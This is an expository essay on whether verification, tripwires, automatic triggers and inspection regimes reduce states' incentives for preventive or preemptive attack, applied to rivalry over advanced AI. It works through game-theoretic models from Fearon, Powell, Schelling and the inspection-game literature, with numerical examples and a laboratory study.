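# Verification, tripwires and automatic pauses as commitment devices: do they make striking first less attractive?

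## Promises that cannot be checked, and the temptation to strike first

A commitment device is an arrangement a party makes now so that breaking a promise later becomes harder, more damaging to itself, or impossible. Governments have tried to build them mainly in arms control, where each side promises to do without some weapon and has little reason to trust the other. They let inspectors in, specify in advance what will count as a violation, and sometimes arrange for a penalty or shutdown to follow automatically. Researchers have since proposed similar devices for rivalry over advanced artificial intelligence.

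Suppose two rival states could each develop a dangerous new weapon, but each would rather that neither had it. The work can go on in secret, and the worst outcome for either state is to hold back while the other finishes. So each may start work on a weapon it does not want, because it cannot see what the other is doing.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the contest for artificial superintelligence, an AI system that would vastly outdo people at nearly all mental tasks, as a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state does best to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to race if it expects its rival to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating even when it is sure the other is honest. Inspection that provides good evidence of a rival's restraint can therefore settle a trust dilemma by itself, but in a prisoner's dilemma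 it would leave each state with a reason to cheat. Their conclusion depends on the assumptions that states put survival first and know that a race could bring war, loss of control over the system or the ruin of their own political order. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake, or thought those dangers small, could face a prisoner's dilemma instead.

The rivals face what political scientists call a commitment problem. Both would gain from a bargain, but at least one cannot convince the other that it will keep its side. Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* that even a sincere promise does not help much when a large shift of power lies ahead, because how a state behaves while its rivals can still resist it is weak evidence of how it will behave once they cannot. The official who makes the promise may also leave office, or come to want different things as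 dominance comes within reach.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

Distrust can lead to war as well as to a race. A state attacks preemptively when it thinks the other side is about to attack, and preventively when it wants to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Bombing missiles as their crews fuel them is preemptive, while bombing a half-finished missile factory two years before it produces any is preventive. "Striking first" covers both, and it includes sabotage as well as open force.

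Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, explains how a state that does not want war can still be tempted to preempt. If striking first brings a large military advantage and war looks very likely anyway, the state expects that its rival will attack if it waits. Precautions make matters worse, because the rival sees them and readies its own forces. Jervis also notes that early theory considered the advantage of striking first and how likely war seemed, but not what each state expected from continued peace. Those expectations can lead to preventive attack. A state may know that nobody means to attack it this year and still strike, because it expects continued peace to leave it at a stronger rival's mercy. Powell (2006) treats preventive war and preemptive attack as closely related, with the same basic commitment mechanism behind both.

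### Arms control as cooperation between potential enemies

The idea that enemies might work together on this danger took shape around 1960. The economist Thomas Schelling and the nuclear strategist Morton Halperin set it out in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), calls the most important book on the subject. The book starts from "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies" in their military affairs, a . phrase Jervis quotes. Schelling and Halperin gave arms control three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to lower the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of any war that does occur.

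Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, explains that both superpowers had an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, since that advantage made war more likely even when both sides had it. Weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate, but were of little use for starting a war, might therefore make both sides safer, and an agreement could reasonably call for more of them. Disarmament in the usual sense was thus not among the aims, and *The Future of Arms Control*, an article of the same period, allows that the level of armament might not fall. Schelling also suggested that each side might let the other build observation posts on its soil, to make up for the limited reach of radar.

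Schelling did not think rivals had to trust each other to reach an understanding. He thought it might be hard to reach a real one unless both sides openly admitted their distrust, and he pointed to ancient despots who exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. His closest contemporary example was a pause in nuclear testing that the superpowers were observing without a signed agreement or inspection rights. He thought the pause held because each side expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too.

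Jervis observes that classic arms control treats the two sides as interchangeable, which is a weakness because some wars start when one government is aggressive and nobody deters it. He credits the unprecedented arms control progress of the Gorbachev years more to change inside the Soviet Union than to technical schemes. Still, he holds that even a highly aggressive state can end up in a war it does not want because each side fears a surprise attack. Arms control can address that danger without assuming that the other government is benign.

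### Closing off options and letting the other side look

One way to make a promise believable is to destroy the means of breaking it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling uses the old example of an army that burns the bridge behind it, so the enemy can no longer hope that it will retreat. But Schelling was writing about threats to fight. A promise of restraint is harder to secure this way, because even if a state scraps its weapons, its engineers still know how to make them.

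That leaves verification, the process of gathering evidence on compliance and judging it. Some of the evidence may come from inspection, in which people or instruments that the host has admitted examine a site, an object or a record. Monitoring is continuous or repeated observation, on site or from a distance, as when a satellite passes over the same building every day. Katzke and Futerman distinguish verification, which makes cheating visible, from commitment devices, which change what each side stands to gain or lose. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh the stakes when survival is in question, so they rest their case mostly on visibility. This distinction becomes less clear once the parties attach a response to discovery. A violation that others will see and answer is less attractive than one that stays hidden, so verification backed by a response is itself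 a commitment device in that broader sense.

Detecting a violation helps little if it happens too late. A breakout is a rapid move, secret or open, from compliance to the forbidden capability. The response window is the time from the start of a breakout until a response can no longer undo its advantage. If a state needs twelve months to build the weapon and its rival's countermeasures take four months to work, the window is eight months, and even perfect evidence in the ninth month would come too late.

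### Tripwires, triggers and defaults

The word "tripwire" has an older military meaning that is easy to confuse with its meaning in verification. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling applied it to the Western garrison in Berlin, made up of some 7,000 American and 12,000 Allied troops. The garrison could not have stopped the Soviet army, but he wrote that its soldiers could die and that their deaths would draw their countries into the war. *The Truth About Tripwires (2021)* disputes that such small forces deter anyone. German attacks on two American destroyers in the autumn of 1941 killed 126 Americans, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Soviet and East German archives show no plan to invade West Berlin, which suggests that the garrison had no attack to deter. Even an attacker who expects the deaths to bring a wider war may try to seize the ground before help arrives.

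In verification, a tripwire is an observable condition that the parties set in advance, along with the response it calls for. Examples include a certain quantity of nuclear material, a test flight beyond a certain range, or a certain number of computer chips in one building. From here on, "tripwire" has only this meaning. The dispute over garrisons is still relevant because a threshold, like a garrison, deters only if the other side expects the response to happen and to be effective.

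An automatic trigger is a rule or mechanism that carries out a response without a new decision, which addresses doubt about whether the response will come. Schelling mentions a Norwegian directive of 1949 that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. He adds that such arrangements can be quite dangerous. The obvious danger is a false alarm, in which a complying party is found in violation and penalised because nobody reviews the finding first.

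A safe default is a design in which a system stops, or stays limited, unless someone renews its permission. Some trains have a handle that the driver must keep holding, and the train brakes when the driver lets go. Unlike an automatic trigger, a safe default doesn't require someone or something to detect the forbidden act, because the system halts whenever the renewal fails to arrive. The drawback is that an innocent delay also stops the system.

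### The chain from rule to response

Any such regime has to supply a rule, observation, a judgement on what the observers found, a response, and a way back to normal. Strategists saw early that these are separate jobs. Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), the journal issue that carried Schelling's essay, has one article on inspection techniques, by Bernard Feld, and another on adjudication and enforcement, by Louis Sohn. The chain can break at any link:

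- The rule can be vague. Schelling thought that the West's commitment to the whole of Berlin was ambiguous enough for it to choose the milder reading when the Wall went up.
- Observation can fall behind evasion, as when a newly discovered way to disguise underground nuclear tests made a test ban look harder to police than it had a year before.
- Judgement can go wrong through false alarms, or stall because a party disputes the evidence for political reasons.
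- The response can fail for want of resolve, particularly against small violations, none of which seems worth a crisis.
- The way back can be missing, so that a penalty outlasts the violation, or one mistaken accusation ends the restraint on both sides for good.

A regime can also decay while every part of it still works. Schelling warned that the strategic reasoning behind an agreement goes out of date quickly, so that a satellite both sides welcome as a source of warning may turn out a year later to be an aid to targeting. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records the suspicion that some people who call agreements unverifiable are hiding their opposition to any agreement, but it grants that real doubts remain about the great majority of proposals.

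### What there is to watch in AI, and why a lead might frighten

AI models like those behind today's chatbots are computer programs that contain a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a training run, computers feed the program examples, measure how far its output is from the desired result, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The largest runs take weeks or months. The trained model is stored as a file, which can be copied or stolen.

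The work requires AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. A data centre is a building that holds these chips in bulk, along with the cables, power and cooling they need. "Compute" commonly means the chips and the processing they do, and engineers often measure that processing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The same chips can also run a finished model for its users, so an observer cannot tell what they are doing just from seeing a building full of them.

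Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about verification largely because they think a superintelligence project using present methods would need the very largest data centres, and other states could see these being built from outside. They concede in a note that this may change if developers learn to spread a training run over distant sites, or if better methods make such runs much smaller.

States may fear a rival's lead in AI because it might bring a sudden military advantage rather than a gradual one. In the worst case, the leader could disable its rival's nuclear forces or block their use, removing the threat of retaliation that keeps the rival safe. Katzke and Futerman think that a nuclear-armed state facing this threat might attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the leader completed its project. They call this attack preemptive, but by the distinction above it is preventive,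 because the attacker fears what its rival will become. They also cite a war game in which states that were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players in a game do not face the consequences of a real war.

Fear can also push a government into the race despite the danger it sees. In an example with invented figures, Katzke and Futerman suppose that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the government regards a Chinese superintelligence as just as fatal as a loss of control, it will go ahead, knowingly accepting a 10% risk of catastrophe for everyone.

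Patell and Guest are more doubtful about the premise. A decisive advantage of this kind, they write, would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at the same time. They also report wide disagreement about how likely preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Hendrycks and colleagues are the proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rivals will deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

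A mistaken fear can still start a war. Governments may also misread who controls an AI system. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by a private company, as an extension of American state power. But uncertainty can also favour restraint. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Patell and Guest argue that the more of these doubts a rival has, the less reassurance it needs to refrain from attacking.

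## When a state gains by striking first, and what verification changes

War destroys things that both sides value, so some division of the disputed land, money or influence should always leave each side better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one, and found two answers convincing. The first is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and reason to bluff about them. The second is the commitment problem.

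Verification helps directly with the problem of private information, because it can make a true statement believable. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders understood the balance of forces in Northeast Asia much better than Russia's did. Fearon notes that the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and that explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Verification affects commitment problems less directly, and its effect depends on what tempts a state to break the bargain.

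In models of this kind, each state is a single decision-maker that weighs gains against costs. Both sides usually know what a war would cost and how likely each is to win it. Fearon adopts these assumptions to find out whether such states could still go to war.

### The advantage of surprise

Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 1, and that war would reduce each state's payoff by 0.1. If A attacks first, it wins with probability 0.65. If B attacks first, A wins with probability 0.40. A can therefore expect 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from attacking, and will keep the peace only if it gets at least that much. B wins with probability 0.60 when it attacks first, so it wants at least 0.60 − 0.1 = 0.50. Together they want 1.05, which is more than there is to divide.

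Fearon's general rule is that peace can sustain itself only if the gain in winning chances from moving first is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the gain is 0.25 and the combined costs are 0.2. Both sides would still prefer some bargains to war. If both attacked at once and A's chance of winning were 0.52, A could expect 0.42 and B 0.38, so an even split would be better for both. But the even split cannot hold, because A would do even better by attacking while B respected it. A would need 0.55 to lose its temptation to attack, which would leave B with 0.45, and B would then do better by attacking. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help, since the victim may not be around to retaliate.

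The gunslingers are in a prisoner's dilemma, so each is tempted to shoot first even with evidence that the other intends to hold his fire. Verification helps here only if it changes the odds of winning. Suppose that observation posts give each side earlier warning, so that A's chance falls to 0.55 when it moves first and rises to 0.45 when it moves second. Each side can then expect only 0.45 from attacking, and any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. Observation that helped one side aim its missiles would instead increase that side's advantage from striking first.

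Striking first can close the range of workable bargains only if it improves a state's odds of winning. If attacking just brings smaller losses than defending, Fearon finds that the range narrows but does not close. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, states that care most about survival may become more cautious.

Fearon doubts that surprise alone has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that some state would always want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that a large first-strike advantage aggravates other causes of war by leaving fewer bargains that can hold. On his account, relatively few costly signals of intent were enough to commit both sides in 1914. If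 so, reducing the gain from surprise is useful even when that gain is too small to rule out every bargain.

### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling asked whether fear of attack could grow on its own, first in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper, and again in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. A householder might shoot a burglar because he thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and the burglar might be about to shoot only because he expects the householder to reason the same way. A small initial danger seems able to grow with each round of this reasoning.

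In Schelling's example, each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks by surprise gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Nobody who understands these payoffs would want to attack. But each side has some known probability of attacking anyway, through error or irrationality, or because its real preferences differ from the ones the other side sees. If a side ignores its own chance of a mistake and the other side's probability of attacking is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. If that probability is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2. The two choices are worth the same when the probability is 0.5, and above that attacking is worth more.

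Schelling found no multiplier between players who calculate and who both know these probabilities. If both probabilities are below the limit, each side knows the other has no reason to strike in self-defence, so fear of the other's fear adds nothing. If one is above the limit, the side that faces it attacks, and the other side, knowing this, attacks too, so further layers of suspicion again add nothing. Fearon notes that Powell later argued, in a 1989 article, that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries.

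With nervous players, though, the danger does grow step by step if each becomes more likely to shoot as he gets more frightened, and each can see the other's fright. Better observation could make this worse by showing each side every precaution the other takes.

Schelling also concluded, against military instinct, that a state can gain by reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, provided that the rival can see it do so, or even by improving the rival's warning system at its own expense. When the other side's probability of a mistaken attack is 0.6, a calculating state attacks, because it expects 0.2 from attacking and 0.1 from waiting. The rival foresees this, and both end up with 0. If the calculating state could not achieve surprise, it would get 0 from attacking and would therefore wait, which is better for both. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who keep separate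 padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### A loss of power that lies ahead

A state may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods, and one of them would win a war today with probability 0.7. It expects that chance to drop to 0.3 tomorrow as its rival grows stronger. The winner of a war today takes everything in both periods, so fighting is worth 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, ignoring the losses from fighting. To avoid war, the rival can concede at most everything today, which is worth 1. Tomorrow it will concede only 0.3, which is what the weakened state could expect to win by fighting. Waiting therefore brings at most 1.3, less than the 1.4 from fighting, so the state attacks.

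If an agreed pause in the rival's programme holds the loss to 0.2, tomorrow's share is 0.5, waiting brings 1.5, and the state no longer gains by attacking. In general, a state with winning chance *p* attacks if the coming loss exceeds 1 − *p*, which is 0.3 here, because today's concession can exceed its expected winnings from a war by at most that amount.

This rule simplifies the argument in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is the total at stake minus what each side could secure by fighting. The two-period limit no longer holds if the loss lasts longer. Adding a third period at the new, lower strength halves the limit to 0.15, so a pause that allows a loss of 0.2 would no longer be enough.

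By contrast, the more war destroys, the less a state gains by striking first. In Powell's model of preventive war, the rivalry has no end and war destroys a share *d* of everything in dispute. States that value the future almost as highly as the present then fight if the fall in the declining state's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − *d*, is greater than *d*. If war destroys a fifth, the threshold is 0.25, so a fall of 0.4 still leads to war but a fall of 0.2 does not. The result also depends on who makes the offers. In Powell's model the declining state makes them, and it keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war. Under that assumption, a fall of 0.4 in the two-period example leads to war only if war would destroy less than about 5% of the total.

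Powell derives the same limit for surprise attacks. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival a chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. A first-strike advantage of 0.25 therefore rules out peace between patient states if war would destroy less than a fifth of what they are disputing.

In such a model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than an attack. Fearon's example of a rising state is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to promise Austria and Germany that they would not push too hard in the Balkans, but he thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Monitoring would have been difficult, and even good monitoring would have left a stronger Russia free to change its policy later. A limit on the growth of Russian strength would have addressed the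 fear directly. Fearon also finds that a rising state can have an interest in limiting its own strength, since this may prevent an attack while it is still weak.

Verification helps a rival believe that such a limit is real. In the two-period example, suppose that the declining state loses 0.2 if the pause is real and 0.4 if it is a cover for continued work, and is unsure which is true. It attacks if it puts the chance of cheating above one half, even if the pause is real.

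The expected length of the advantage matters too. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may expect an American lead in AI to last only until they catch up or gain other strengths. In that case, a commitment to restraint has to last only until then. This fits the arithmetic, in which a state can tolerate a larger loss if its period of weakness is shorter.

Some concessions shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon argues that a main reason was that the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. In Fearon's model of such bargaining, the states never fight if small concessions cause only small changes in power, but a sudden jump in power can cause a war. Powell shows that when war is destructive, the jump must be fairly large to cause one, at least 0.25 if war destroys a fifth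 of the stakes. This suggests that rivals who disarm or open up secret sites would be safer doing so in small steps than in one that left one of them exposed.

Powell also describes a motive for war that does not require a shift in power. Deterring an attack means paying for armed forces year after year, and a state may decide that a war to remove the threat would be cheaper. Verified limits on both sides' forces reduce that spending, though Powell's argument doesn't establish how large the reduction would need to be.

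### Acting on suspicion

In these examples, the loss of power was either known or had known odds. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from governments choosing to invest in their militaries, rather than from economic growth, which governments mostly do not choose. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the government from investing, and peace prevails. If the investment can stay hidden, the government may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this, so it may strike without conclusive evidence of an investment.

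A much simpler rule than their model shows how suspicion can lead a state to attack. Suppose the attacker loses 1 by attacking. If a breakout is under way, the attack has a 0.6 probability of stopping it, which would avert a loss of 10. The state then gains by attacking if the probability of a breakout exceeds 1 / (0.6 × 10), or about 0.167. In general, the threshold is the loss from attacking divided by the product of the chance of success and the loss averted. A state that puts the probability of a breakout at 0.20 attacks, even though it thinks there is a 0.80 probability that its rival is innocent.

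Inspection can keep a suspicious state from attacking. Suppose inspectors catch 80% of breakouts and wrongly accuse 5% of innocent states. Out of 1,000 rivals under the same suspicion, 200 are cheating and 800 are not. The inspectors raise the alarm over 160 cheats and 40 innocent states, and clear the other 40 cheats and 760 innocent states. The probability of a breakout is 160 in 200, or 0.80, after an alarm, and 40 in 800, or 0.05, after a clean inspection, which is well below the threshold. The suspicious state therefore attacks only the 200 rivals that inspectors accused, instead of all 1,000.

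Inspections may also deter cheating. The share of cheats could fall below the assumed 0.20 because, on Debs and Monteiro's argument, a government is less likely to start cheating if it expects its rival to find out in time. How likely detection must be to have this effect can be studied with inspection games, which are models of a contest between an inspector and a party that may cheat.

The loss averted is often the most uncertain number. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks it more than 50% likely that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had investigated the question put the chance at under 10%. If a 50% chance corresponds to the loss of 10 in the example, a 10% chance corresponds to a loss of 2, and the threshold for attacking rises from 0.167 to 0.83. A government that agreed with the reader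 would not attack even after the inspectors raised the alarm. This disagreement matters more than any plausible improvement in the inspectors' error rates.

### How an alarm can bring on an attack

The same inspection can also start a war. If the suspicious state initially sees a 0.10 probability that its rival is cheating, instead of 0.20, it is below its threshold for attacking and leaves its rival alone without an inspection. In 1,000 such cases, inspectors with the same error rates would raise the alarm over 80 of the 100 cheats and 45 of the 900 innocent states. An alarm would therefore raise the probability of cheating to 0.64, and the suspicious state would attack.

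| | Suspicion 0.20 before inspection | Suspicion 0.10 before inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per 1,000 cases without inspection | 1,000 | 0 |
| Attacks per 1,000 cases with inspection | 200 | 125 |
| Of these, attacks on innocent states | 40 | 45 |

With these figures, an inspection prevents attacks when the initial suspicion is between about 0.17 and 0.49. Above 0.49, even a clean result leaves so much doubt that the state attacks. Between about 0.012 and 0.17, the state would have stayed at peace without an inspection, but attacks after an alarm. The attacker may regard that as a gain, since most of the alarms are true and it would otherwise have missed the breakouts. Anyone trying to prevent war has reason to ask, before the parties set up inspections, what they will do after an alarm.

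Even an accurate alarm can do harm. Delaney thinks that more shared knowledge of what each side's most advanced AI can do would probably reduce the risk of war, but warns that a country might learn something about its rival's progress that worries it more. In the two-period example, the declining state waits when it expects a loss of 0.2, but attacks if an accurate report shows that the loss will be 0.4.

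A second inspection can clear an innocent state after a false alarm only if it rarely misses a breakout. If a second, independent inspection with the same error rates as the first finds nothing, a suspicion of 0.80 falls only to about 0.46, still far above the threshold of 0.167, because a clean result from inspectors who miss one breakout in five is weak evidence of innocence. If the second team misses only one breakout in a hundred, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 0.04. The follow-up inspection therefore needs wider access or better instruments than the routine one, and it has to finish within the response window.

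It also helps if the alarmed state can do something short of attacking. At a suspicion of 0.80, the attack is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 3.8. If a supervised shutdown of the suspect site subtracted only 0.2 instead of 1, it would be worth more than the attack as long as it stopped a breakout more than half the time. A shutdown is also easier to reverse than a bombing if the suspected state turns out to be innocent. Without such an option, the alarmed state can only attack or do nothing, and attacking is worth far more in this calculation.

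In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) describe a kind of state that would rather be attacked than let inspectors in, because inspections would damage its standing too much at home and abroad. In their model, a weaker state decides whether to build a bomb and, if it has not built one, whether to open its facilities. The stronger state does not know how much opening up would harm the weaker one, and its intelligence is right more than half the time but not always. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser thought Saddam Hussein's last-minute behaviour in 2003 was consistent with preferring an attack to inspections.

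In their model, the stronger state may attack a weaker state that has built no bomb but refuses inspection, even when the stronger state's intelligence correctly reports that there is no bomb. This can happen because the intelligence is fallible, so its report is not proof. Less accurate intelligence makes the stronger state more aggressive, while highly accurate intelligence makes it more cautious. *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (2018), by the same three economists, allows that a state without a bomb might want to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad.

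Ambiguity can also protect a weak state, however. Jelnov and colleagues contrast their model with one that Baliga and Sjöström published in 2008, in which an opportunistic strong state wants to attack only if the weak state does not have the weapon. In that model, the weak state can deter an attack by leaving its rival unsure whether it is armed, and greater ambiguity makes the weak state less likely to build the weapon. An inspection that proved it unarmed would remove its protection. Which model applies depends on whether the stronger state wants to destroy the weapon or is held back by fear of it. If fear holds it back, the weaker state has good reason to ask for some other protection before it allows inspections.

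### Leaders who do not weigh it this way

All of this assumes that a government revises its beliefs when new evidence arrives, and Fearon gives a reason to doubt that. If leaders reasoned like the states in his model, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes convince them that their own chances in a war were worse than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revised their opinion of a rival's willingness to fight. A leader whose suspicion stays at 0.20 after a clean inspection will attack, just as they would have without the inspection.

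Those who decide on war do not always bear its costs. Fearon notes that much of the cost falls on soldiers and citizens, which the models leave out. In the suspicion example, a leader who felt only a quarter of the cost of attacking would attack whenever the probability of a breakout exceeded about 0.042, and so would attack even after a clean inspection had reduced it to 0.05. Powell describes a related case in which a country goes to war abroad because its factions cannot trust each other to keep to a division of power at home. The war would not occur if the country were a single actor.

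Rivals also have to guess at each other's thresholds. A government that opens its sites to inspectors can estimate how much their report should lower its rival's suspicion, but it doesn't know how low that suspicion must be for the rival not to strike first.

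## How likely and how fast a violation must be found

Inspection affects the choices of the inspected state as well as those of its suspicious rival. A government that is thinking of cheating weighs what it would gain against the chance that others will find out. Let *g* be its gain if nobody detects the violation and *l* its loss if somebody does, both measured against compliance, which is worth 0. If the probability of detection is *d*, cheating is worth (1 − *d*)*g* − *dl* on average. Compliance pays at least as well when

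*d* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *l*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors have to catch half of all violations. If the loss is four times the gain, 20% is enough. If the gain is ten times the loss, as it might be for a weapon that protected its owner from most punishment, they need to catch 91%.

The loss depends on what happens after detection. Suppose the loss is four times the gain, but rivals respond to only half of the violations they detect, and the violator keeps its gain when they do nothing. Detection must then be 40% likely, instead of 20%, to deter cheating. If rivals respond to fewer than one in five detected violations, even certain detection does not deter it.

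False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they make compliance less rewarding. If a complying state has a probability *a* of suffering the same loss through a false alarm, the required detection probability rises to (*g* + *al*) / (*g* + *l*). When the loss is four times the gain, a 5% chance of a false alarm raises the required detection probability from 20% to 24%.

### Why both sides keep each other guessing

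The formula treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors choose where and when to look, and a cheat tries to guess their choice. Game theorists have studied this contest since the 1960s, beginning with problems in arms control and disarmament, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding the best inspection scheme against a party that plans its violation strategically, ideally a scheme that leads that party to comply.

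*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes a simple inspection game in which one player decides whether to violate a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. The violator gains *g* but receives a larger penalty *p* if an inspection finds the violation. Inspecting costs the inspector *k*, but finding a violation earns a larger reward *r*.

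If the inspector always looked, the other player would never violate the rule, and looking would be a waste of money. If the inspector never looked, the other player would always violate it, and looking would be worthwhile. So each player has to randomise, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options. The inspector looks with probability *g*/*p*, which is the same threshold as before because a violator who is caught has a net loss of *l* = *p* − *g*. The other player violates the rule with probability *k*/*r*.

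The violation rate in this model is *k*/*r*, which does not include the penalty, so a heavier penalty leaves the rate unchanged. Suppose a violation gains 5, an inspection costs 5 and catching a violation earns the inspector 10. With a penalty of 6, the inspector inspects 83% of the time and the other player violates 50% of the time. Raising the penalty to 25 cuts inspections to 20%, but violations stay at 50%. The heavier penalty would at first discourage violations, but inspectors would then find fewer and inspect less often, until violating became attractive again.

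This result depends on what inspectors want. It applies to a government that cuts the inspection budget when inspectors find nothing, but an agency with a fixed mandate may keep inspecting anyway. The result also depends on who receives the penalty. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) gives the standard prediction for a game in which an authority uses fines and bonuses: fines deter violations, while bonuses for compliance encourage them. The reasoning works if the authority collects the fines and pays the bonuses itself, because a larger fine then makes inspection more rewarding and a bonus makes it more expensive. In the accompanying experiment, fines were effective.

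### Counting the visits

Inspectors usually have fewer visits than they would like, and the host can count them. The RAND mathematician Melvin Dresher studied this problem in the early 1960s. In his game, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes it, an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the other side violates the agreement in at most one period.

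Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two years, and a violator gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught. If the violator can predict the year of the visit, it cheats in the other year. The inspector therefore does best to choose at random, visiting in the first year with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. Violating in the first year then has an expected gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Waiting also has an expected gain of 1/3, because with probability 1/3 the visit has already been used and the violator can cheat safely in the second year. Otherwise the visit is still to come, so the violator complies and gains 0.

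If the host could not tell whether the first year's inspection had taken place, the inspector could choose either year with equal odds, and the host's expected gain from violating would fall to zero. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives remote surveillance as an example of inspection that the other side may be unable to observe. A host knows when an on-site visit has happened, which helps it plan around the visit.

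### Announcing the odds and keeping to them

The Israeli mathematician Michael Maschler extended Dresher's game by letting the inspector announce its plan first and commit to following it. *Recursive Inspection Games* calls this "inspector leadership" and finds that it increases the inspector's payoff.

For example, suppose the inspector's side loses 10 from an undetected violation, 4 from a detected one, and 1 for each visit. The other side again gains 5 from a violation and loses 25 if caught. When both sides choose at once, the inspector visits 20% of the time and the other side cheats one time in six. At that rate of cheating, a visit reduces the average loss from violations by 1, which equals the loss from making the visit. The inspector's side loses about 1.67 on average.

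If the inspector instead announces that it will visit 21% of the time, one percentage point more than before, and the other side believes it, cheating is worth 5 − 0.21 × 25 = −0.25. The other side therefore always complies, and the inspector's side loses only 0.21 on average from its visits.

The inspector must keep making the planned visits even after the other side complies, when each visit finds no violation and skipping one would save money. If the other side expects the inspector to skip visits, the plan fails. Announcing the visits is therefore a promise that needs its own commitment device, such as a number of visits set by treaty and paid for in advance. The inspector should publish the odds of a visit but keep the dates and places secret until the visits begin.

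Announcing the odds of inspection also changes the effect of penalties. With a penalty of 6, the inspector has to promise visits slightly more than 83% of the time, while with a penalty of 25, slightly more than 20% is enough. The other side complies in both cases, so a heavier penalty reduces the inspections needed without causing more violations.

### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the version without an announced plan on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The participants first earned money in a quiz. A computer then made half of them potential thieves and half inspectors, roles they kept for 30 rounds. Each round, it formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check on one of the potential thieves and earned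 10 for discovering a theft.

The penalty was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Half the sessions began with the low penalty and half with the high one, so Rauhut and Junker could separate the effect of the penalty from that of experience. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the averages for individual rounds.

| | Predicted | Observed, low penalty first | Observed, high penalty first |
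|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, penalty of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Inspection, penalty of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Theft, penalty of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, penalty of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The heavier penalty reduced inspection, but by much less than the theory predicted. Contrary to the theory, it also reduced theft. Rauhut and Junker came closest to reproducing this pattern with simulated players when about half of each player's decision was random. They concluded that punishment deters because people do not fully follow the strategic reasoning. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), Rauhut adds that people learn only slowly in such situations.

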